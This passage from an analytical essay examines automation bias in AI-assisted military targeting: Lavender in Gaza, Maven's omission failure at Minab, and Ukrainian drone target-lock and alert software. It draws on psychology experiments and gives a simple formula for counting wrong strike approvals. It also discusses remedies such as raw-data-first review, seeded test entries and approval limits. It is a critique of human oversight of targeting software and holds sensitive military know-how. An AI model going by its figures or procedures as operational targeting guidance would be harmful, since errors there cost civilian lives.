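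Small Wars Journal describes the rule differently, as a ban on using AI during the final stage. Taken literally, that would forbid target lock, which Ukrainian crews use openly. UNITED24 Media's version fits their practice better, but it doesn't specify how close to impact a person must check the target. A Bulava operator who confirms a truck at 300 metres and then loses the signal has probably verified the target. It is less clear whether a Hornet operator has verified his if he approves a box around a distant object and the link fails several minutes before impact.

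In August 2026, states were still negotiating at the United Nations over possible rules for autonomous weapons and had agreed nothing binding. Protocol I's duty to cancel a mistaken attack still applies. With no link to the drone, its crew cannot see a mistake through the camera or call the drone off, so the commander has to consider before launch what might change on the way.

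## How automation bias enters each chain

A rule that a person must approve every strike protects people only if that person sometimes disagrees with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output or lack of warnings instead of checking for oneself, makes disagreement less likely. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on experiments with simulated flight, Skitka distinguishes two errors. People make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An officer could make a commission error by approving a strike on a civilian because the software listed him, or an omission error by assuming an outdated file is current because no warning appeared.

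Confirmation bias is separate from automation bias and can occur without a machine. The drone crew in Uruzgan and the strike cell in Kabul both read ordinary behaviour as support for what they already believed. The two biases can combine when a viewer believes a label on a screen and then looks for reasons to keep believing it. Switching off the software would remove the label, but the viewer could still get the same belief from an intercepted phone call or a colleague.

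### Simulated flight with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. It involved 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today (2000), and Skitka's NASA report appears to describe the same study in detail. The students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving circle while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

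Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Even so, they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the others.

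The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. But those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. They seem to have left monitoring the gauges to the aid, a mistake people can make even with a machine they don't much trust.

These students faced no consequences for pressing the wrong button, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to its size among soldiers. In a companion study, the bias persisted among pilots flying in pairs, which suggests that professional training and the presence of a colleague do not remove it.

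### Identifying aircraft in seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment with a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. Each participant had five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The experimenters described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

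Participants changed 23 percent of their answers. When the advice came from AI, people who knew a little about AI deferred most, changing an estimated 25 percent of their answers, compared with 20 percent for those who knew least and 16 percent for those who knew most. But changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so it may have been sensible for them to take advice.

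Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the original study who were of similar age and had also attended university. This time they looked specifically for commission errors, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for the other group. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' much better performance during practice.

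The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, but whether the source was a machine or a person made little difference. Some of what looks like deference to machines may therefore be deference to any adviser with good credentials.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would suggest that people distrust machines more often than they over-trust them. That figure is doubtful because the count of trials for the cadets seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, leaving nothing to reject. They count 516 trials for the cadets, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had.

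The result is encouraging about young officers who can see the evidence and have already made up their own minds. However, the experiment did not test omission errors, and the cadets were answering a survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The experiment may also understate the problem, because people in all three targeting chains usually see the machine's label before they make a judgement, and so have no earlier answer to defend.

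### Experiments on decisions to strike

In an experiment reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants acted as drone operators. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then chose whether to fire a missile.

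When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases and their decision about killing in 61.9 percent. In those cases, the robot's random advice lowered their accuracy from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, removing most of their advantage over guessing. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make people uncertain, not to copy military procedure. The task is most relevant to a crew that glimpses a blurred shape, and much less to an analyst who can replay the video.

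The largest military experiment suggests the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from software. The difference was greatest when many civilians were likely to die, and it disappeared when participants had more detailed information about the target.

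These personnel were much more like the officers in Gaza than American students are, and the finding seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers simply obey software. But the experiment compared two sources of advice and didn't measure how often participants noticed that a target was wrong. People can prefer human intelligence and still check both kinds badly. Participants also had no superior shouting for more targets. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

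Experts doing familiar work may be less vulnerable to automation bias than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used paid online volunteers, or experts doing an unfamiliar task. Where experts did something like their real work, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent.

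*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent. For inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent. Expertise clearly reduced the bias but did not remove it, even though the radiologists were doing a familiar task with the evidence in front of them.

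None of these participants was under fire. Accidents in combat show that crews can rely on automated systems too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air defence system misidentified friendly aircraft, killing three people, partly because it was established practice for crews to rely on the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the opposite failure in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

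### Counting wrong approvals

A simple formula shows what is at stake when a reviewer misses the machine's mistakes:

W = N × e × (1 − c)

The number of wrong approvals is W = Ne(1 − c), where N is the number of nominated targets, e is the share of nominations that are wrong, and c is the share of those wrong nominations that the reviewer catches. With Lavender's 37,000 names and an error rate of 10 percent, 3,700 entries are wrong. If the reviewers catch none of them, they wrongly approve all 3,700. If they catch half, they wrongly approve 1,850.

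Commission errors lower c, and so does a check that tests for the wrong thing, such as the male-voice check in Gaza. Suppose that officers heard a woman's voice for 370 of the 3,700 wrong entries and rejected all 370. The overall value of c would be 0.1, and the officers would still approve 3,330 wrong entries, all of them men. For wrongly listed men, c is zero however carefully the officers listen, because a civilian man passes the check as easily as a militant does.

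Changing the threshold for the list affects both N and e. If a commander adds 10,000 names and 30 percent of them are wrong, the number of wrong entries rises by 3,000, from 3,700 to 6,700. The list is then 27 percent longer but contains 81 percent more wrong entries. Reviewers would have to catch almost half of the wrong entries to return to 3,700 wrong approvals.

An approval doesn't necessarily lead to a death, so the number of wrongly listed men killed could be far below W. The formula also leaves out people killed alongside correctly identified militants, so it can't be used to estimate either a minimum or a maximum number of civilian deaths.

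### Gaza: a score with no evidence opened

Lavender rated people from 1 to 100, but a rating of 90 means a 90 percent chance that someone is a militant only if someone has checked that about nine in ten people with that rating are militants. A program's confidence can differ widely from its accuracy. In a 2021 American test, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence rating was 90 percent, according to Air Force Times. A general called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

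The officers said the procedure in Gaza did not require them to open the intelligence behind a name. A later experiment in Skitka's NASA report suggests why that matters. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine was on fire, and told them how reliable each source was. The students could see both sources, and they showed no overall preference for the computer and usually followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people don't look at the other evidence, not because they look at it and dismiss it.

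Automation bias may not be the right name for what followed. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than the operator's psychology. They also think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. The officers' testimony supports this last point, since they said they had to treat the list almost as an order. *Black Box Warfare* supports it too. If Israeli personnel tend to be wary of software when they can choose freely, an order explains blanket approval better than a natural urge to obey a machine does.

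Automation bias still played a part. B., the officer who gave the 20-second figure, said that staff dropped their extra checks once the software seemed to be right most of the time. The radiologists similarly learned to trust the AI from ten correct suggestions. The early sample in Gaza would have had the same effect on commanders, who then required everyone else to trust the software.

The list also narrowed what an officer could consider. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine ranks highest, from a "triage trap", in which the alternatives never reach the commander. An officer who saw only a name and a rating would have had to think for himself that the phone might have changed hands, or that the man might be a policeman.

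### Maven: silence read as good news

Maven's image recognition can lead to commission errors because an analyst may accept its labels too readily. The analyst can at least see the picture and compare it with the label.

The Minab failure, as people in the Pentagon's internal review described it, was an omission error, because some staff had relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence. How much staff can infer from the absence of a warning depends on whether the software checks for outdated entries. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 entries are out of date. A program that detects 80 percent of them would flag 16 and leave four unflagged, while one that doesn't check dates would leave all 20 unflagged. An unflagged entry may look the same on screen in both cases, so staff need to know which checks the software has run, as well as whether it found a problem.

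The students in the flight simulator missed about 40 percent of the events their aid did not announce, even though they knew it could miss some. A warning in Maven's manual that data may be out of date would therefore probably not have been enough.

Speed adds to this risk. RUSI warns that when people and machines work together at different speeds, the technology may end up driving human decisions instead of supporting them. Tech Brew reports researchers' concern that operators who leave the analysis to software for long enough become less able to catch its mistakes. For Central Command, this danger would grow the longer Maven's new warnings worked well. Kahn and colleagues cite a literature review that found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

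### Ukraine: boxes, gaps and inherited markers

A coloured box on a live feed draws a Ukrainian operator's attention to an object before the operator has formed an opinion about it. This helps when thirty feeds are on the screen, but the colour also suggests what the object is. None of the colours The New York Times described in the command post its reporters visited stood for a civilian. An orange frame means that friend and foe are hard to tell apart, so an operator who sees one around a car may ask whose soldiers are in it, and not whether it holds soldiers at all. This matters little in an empty tree line but much more on a road that civilians use.

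Omission errors come from targets the software leaves unmarked. By the defence ministry's figures, Avengers misses 30 percent of visible vehicles and equipment. According to Air Force Times, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

In a hypothetical set of feeds showing 100 visible vehicles, staff working without software would notice 50, and Avengers would flag 70. If the staff keep watching as before and notice half of the remaining 30, the total rises to 85. If they stop searching and wait for alerts, it stays at 70. They still do better than they would without the software, as Skitka's students did, but the 30 missed vehicles will tend to be the best hidden ones, and some may be guns. Such omissions mostly endanger Ukrainian soldiers, but they endanger civilians when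 the software marks a truck but not the people standing beside it, and the operator looks only at the truck.

Automation bias can enter a third way, through the shared map. Once someone posts an object to Delta, every later user sees a symbol with a label, whether the first identification was careful or hasty. The label may have begun as an Avengers alert that a tired reviewer accepted. To a strike crew, it then looks like a human report, and even a crew sceptical of software has no particular reason to doubt it. The crew can trace the label back to the original picture but may not do so when rushed.

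Ukraine's chain has one advantage over the other two, which is that a reviewer who doubts an alert can usually open the picture in seconds, and a crew can send a drone to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers cases in which readers erred even though they could see the evidence, but another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. A rating based on months of phone data is much harder to verify than a picture of a howitzer.

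### Whether the second look is independent

A Ukrainian strike crew gets new evidence by looking at the target again through its own camera, but someone has already told the crew what it will find. A pilot sent to hit a howitzer under a net will look for a barrel and may mistake a log for one.

Expectation can affect what even trained people believe they saw. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots on flights with automation failures. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A drone pilot may likewise sincerely report seeing a barrel that was not there.

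Adding a second person doesn't by itself prevent automation bias. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs shared the same tasks. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The two members of each pair watched the same display and had the same aid, much as a pilot and navigator share one feed and one description of the target.

The second look therefore provides independent evidence, but the crew's judgement of it is only partly independent. It works well against errors that the new picture plainly contradicts. The Nemesis crew turned back from the mansion because nothing on the night camera matched the building in the briefing. It works less well when the picture is ambiguous, because the crew then uses the briefing to fill in what the camera doesn't show. If, for example, a crew with no briefing would catch 60 of 100 wrongly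 labelled objects and a briefed crew would catch only 20, the briefing would double the number of wrong objects attacked, from 40 to 80.

Those numbers are invented, but Ukraine could measure the real ones. A command post could show a recorded approach to two groups of pilots, give the label to only one group and ask both what the object is. In live operations a crew needs some description to choose between anti-armour and anti-infantry munitions, but someone else at the command post could watch the feed without reading the marker and name the object first. Modern War Institute mentions a better independent check, an electronic warfare team that recognises a radio emitter which a video analyst cannot. That team can also be wrong, but it won't mistake a log for a barrel.

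### What the evidence says about remedies

Showing the raw data before the machine's conclusion has the best support. Skitka's students made balanced choices when the gauges and the computer were equally prominent, and the cadets, who gave their own answer first, seldom followed wrong advice. Neither experiment compared the two orders directly, and the students did a written exercise without time pressure. This approach suits drone video well, because an operator can name an object before a label appears. For a name on a list, an officer would first have to read the calls, locations and contacts and write down a judgement, which takes far longer than 20 seconds.

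An explanation from the software is a weaker substitute. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations closed the gap between human and machine sources and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. But if explanations make people more willing to approve, the result improves only when the recommendation is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

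Armies could also require a recorded reason for each approval. In the closest test, Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. Skitka likewise found no benefit from adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, or from telling students that they must verify. An officer who has to type a reason 50 times a day will probably start pasting the same one, though even a pasted reason would help investigators later. The requirement might work better if the reason had to cite evidence that did not come from the software, because the officer would then have to open another source.

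Training has mixed results. Students whom Skitka taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still scored significantly lower on diagnosis than those who received correct suggestions. Warning people about the bias is easy and seems to help a little with commission errors, but it does little to prevent omission errors like the one at Minab.

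Supervisors could measure c directly by seeding the queue with entries they know to be false. If reviewers catch 20 of 100 planted entries, c is about 0.2. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because the male-voice check would catch every entry for a woman and miss every entry for a man with a borrowed phone. The system must also make it impossible for a planted entry to reach a weapon. Seeding may also keep reviewers alert, since people seem to check more when they see an aid fail, but none of these experiments tested that in targeting.

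A separate team can estimate the other unknown, e, by taking a random sample of nominations and examining each one thoroughly without seeing the software's score. With estimates of both e and c, a commander could calculate W for the current list instead of relying on an accuracy figure from the first weeks of a war. The team would need a new sample whenever the threshold changed. Sampling can't protect a person whose name falls outside the sample, so it can justify suspending a list but never approving an entry.

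A limit on approvals per hour, by contrast, would reduce N however long an officer spent on each name, and W would fall in proportion. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 names an hour, while a limit of six would allow ten minutes for each. The officer might still spend 20 seconds and wait, as B. already had time to spare. Shereshevsky gives another reason to restrict volume. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies used to leave many alone because they could not find or process them all. Software removes that restraint even when every target is correct. He and a colleague suggest stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that rely on such software, or allowing those strikes only against high-value targets.

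### Unaided people also make mistakes

The strongest reply to all this is that reviewers without software also make mistakes. Skitka's students did better overall with an imperfect aid than without one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. B. preferred a statistical method to a grieving soldier, and he may have been right. According to a reader's summary of the tables in *Black Box Warfare*, posted on Schneier on Security, personnel with stronger feelings of vengeance approved more strikes.

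In the best-known comparison for military image analysis, people did better than software. The Pentagon's 2024 figures were about 84 percent for human analysts and 60 percent for Maven. If these are shares of correct labels, an analyst checking Maven would have had to catch 60 percent of its errors just to match an analyst working alone. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2024, and today's software may well outperform the analysts in that test.

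Software can lower the error rate and still produce more errors, because it also changes the number of targets. An unaided staff that nominates 100 targets and gets 16 percent wrong makes 16 errors. If software halves the error rate but lets the same staff nominate 1,000 targets, they make 80. A commander could call this an improvement in accuracy and a success for the war effort, but five times as many people or buildings would be on the list by mistake.
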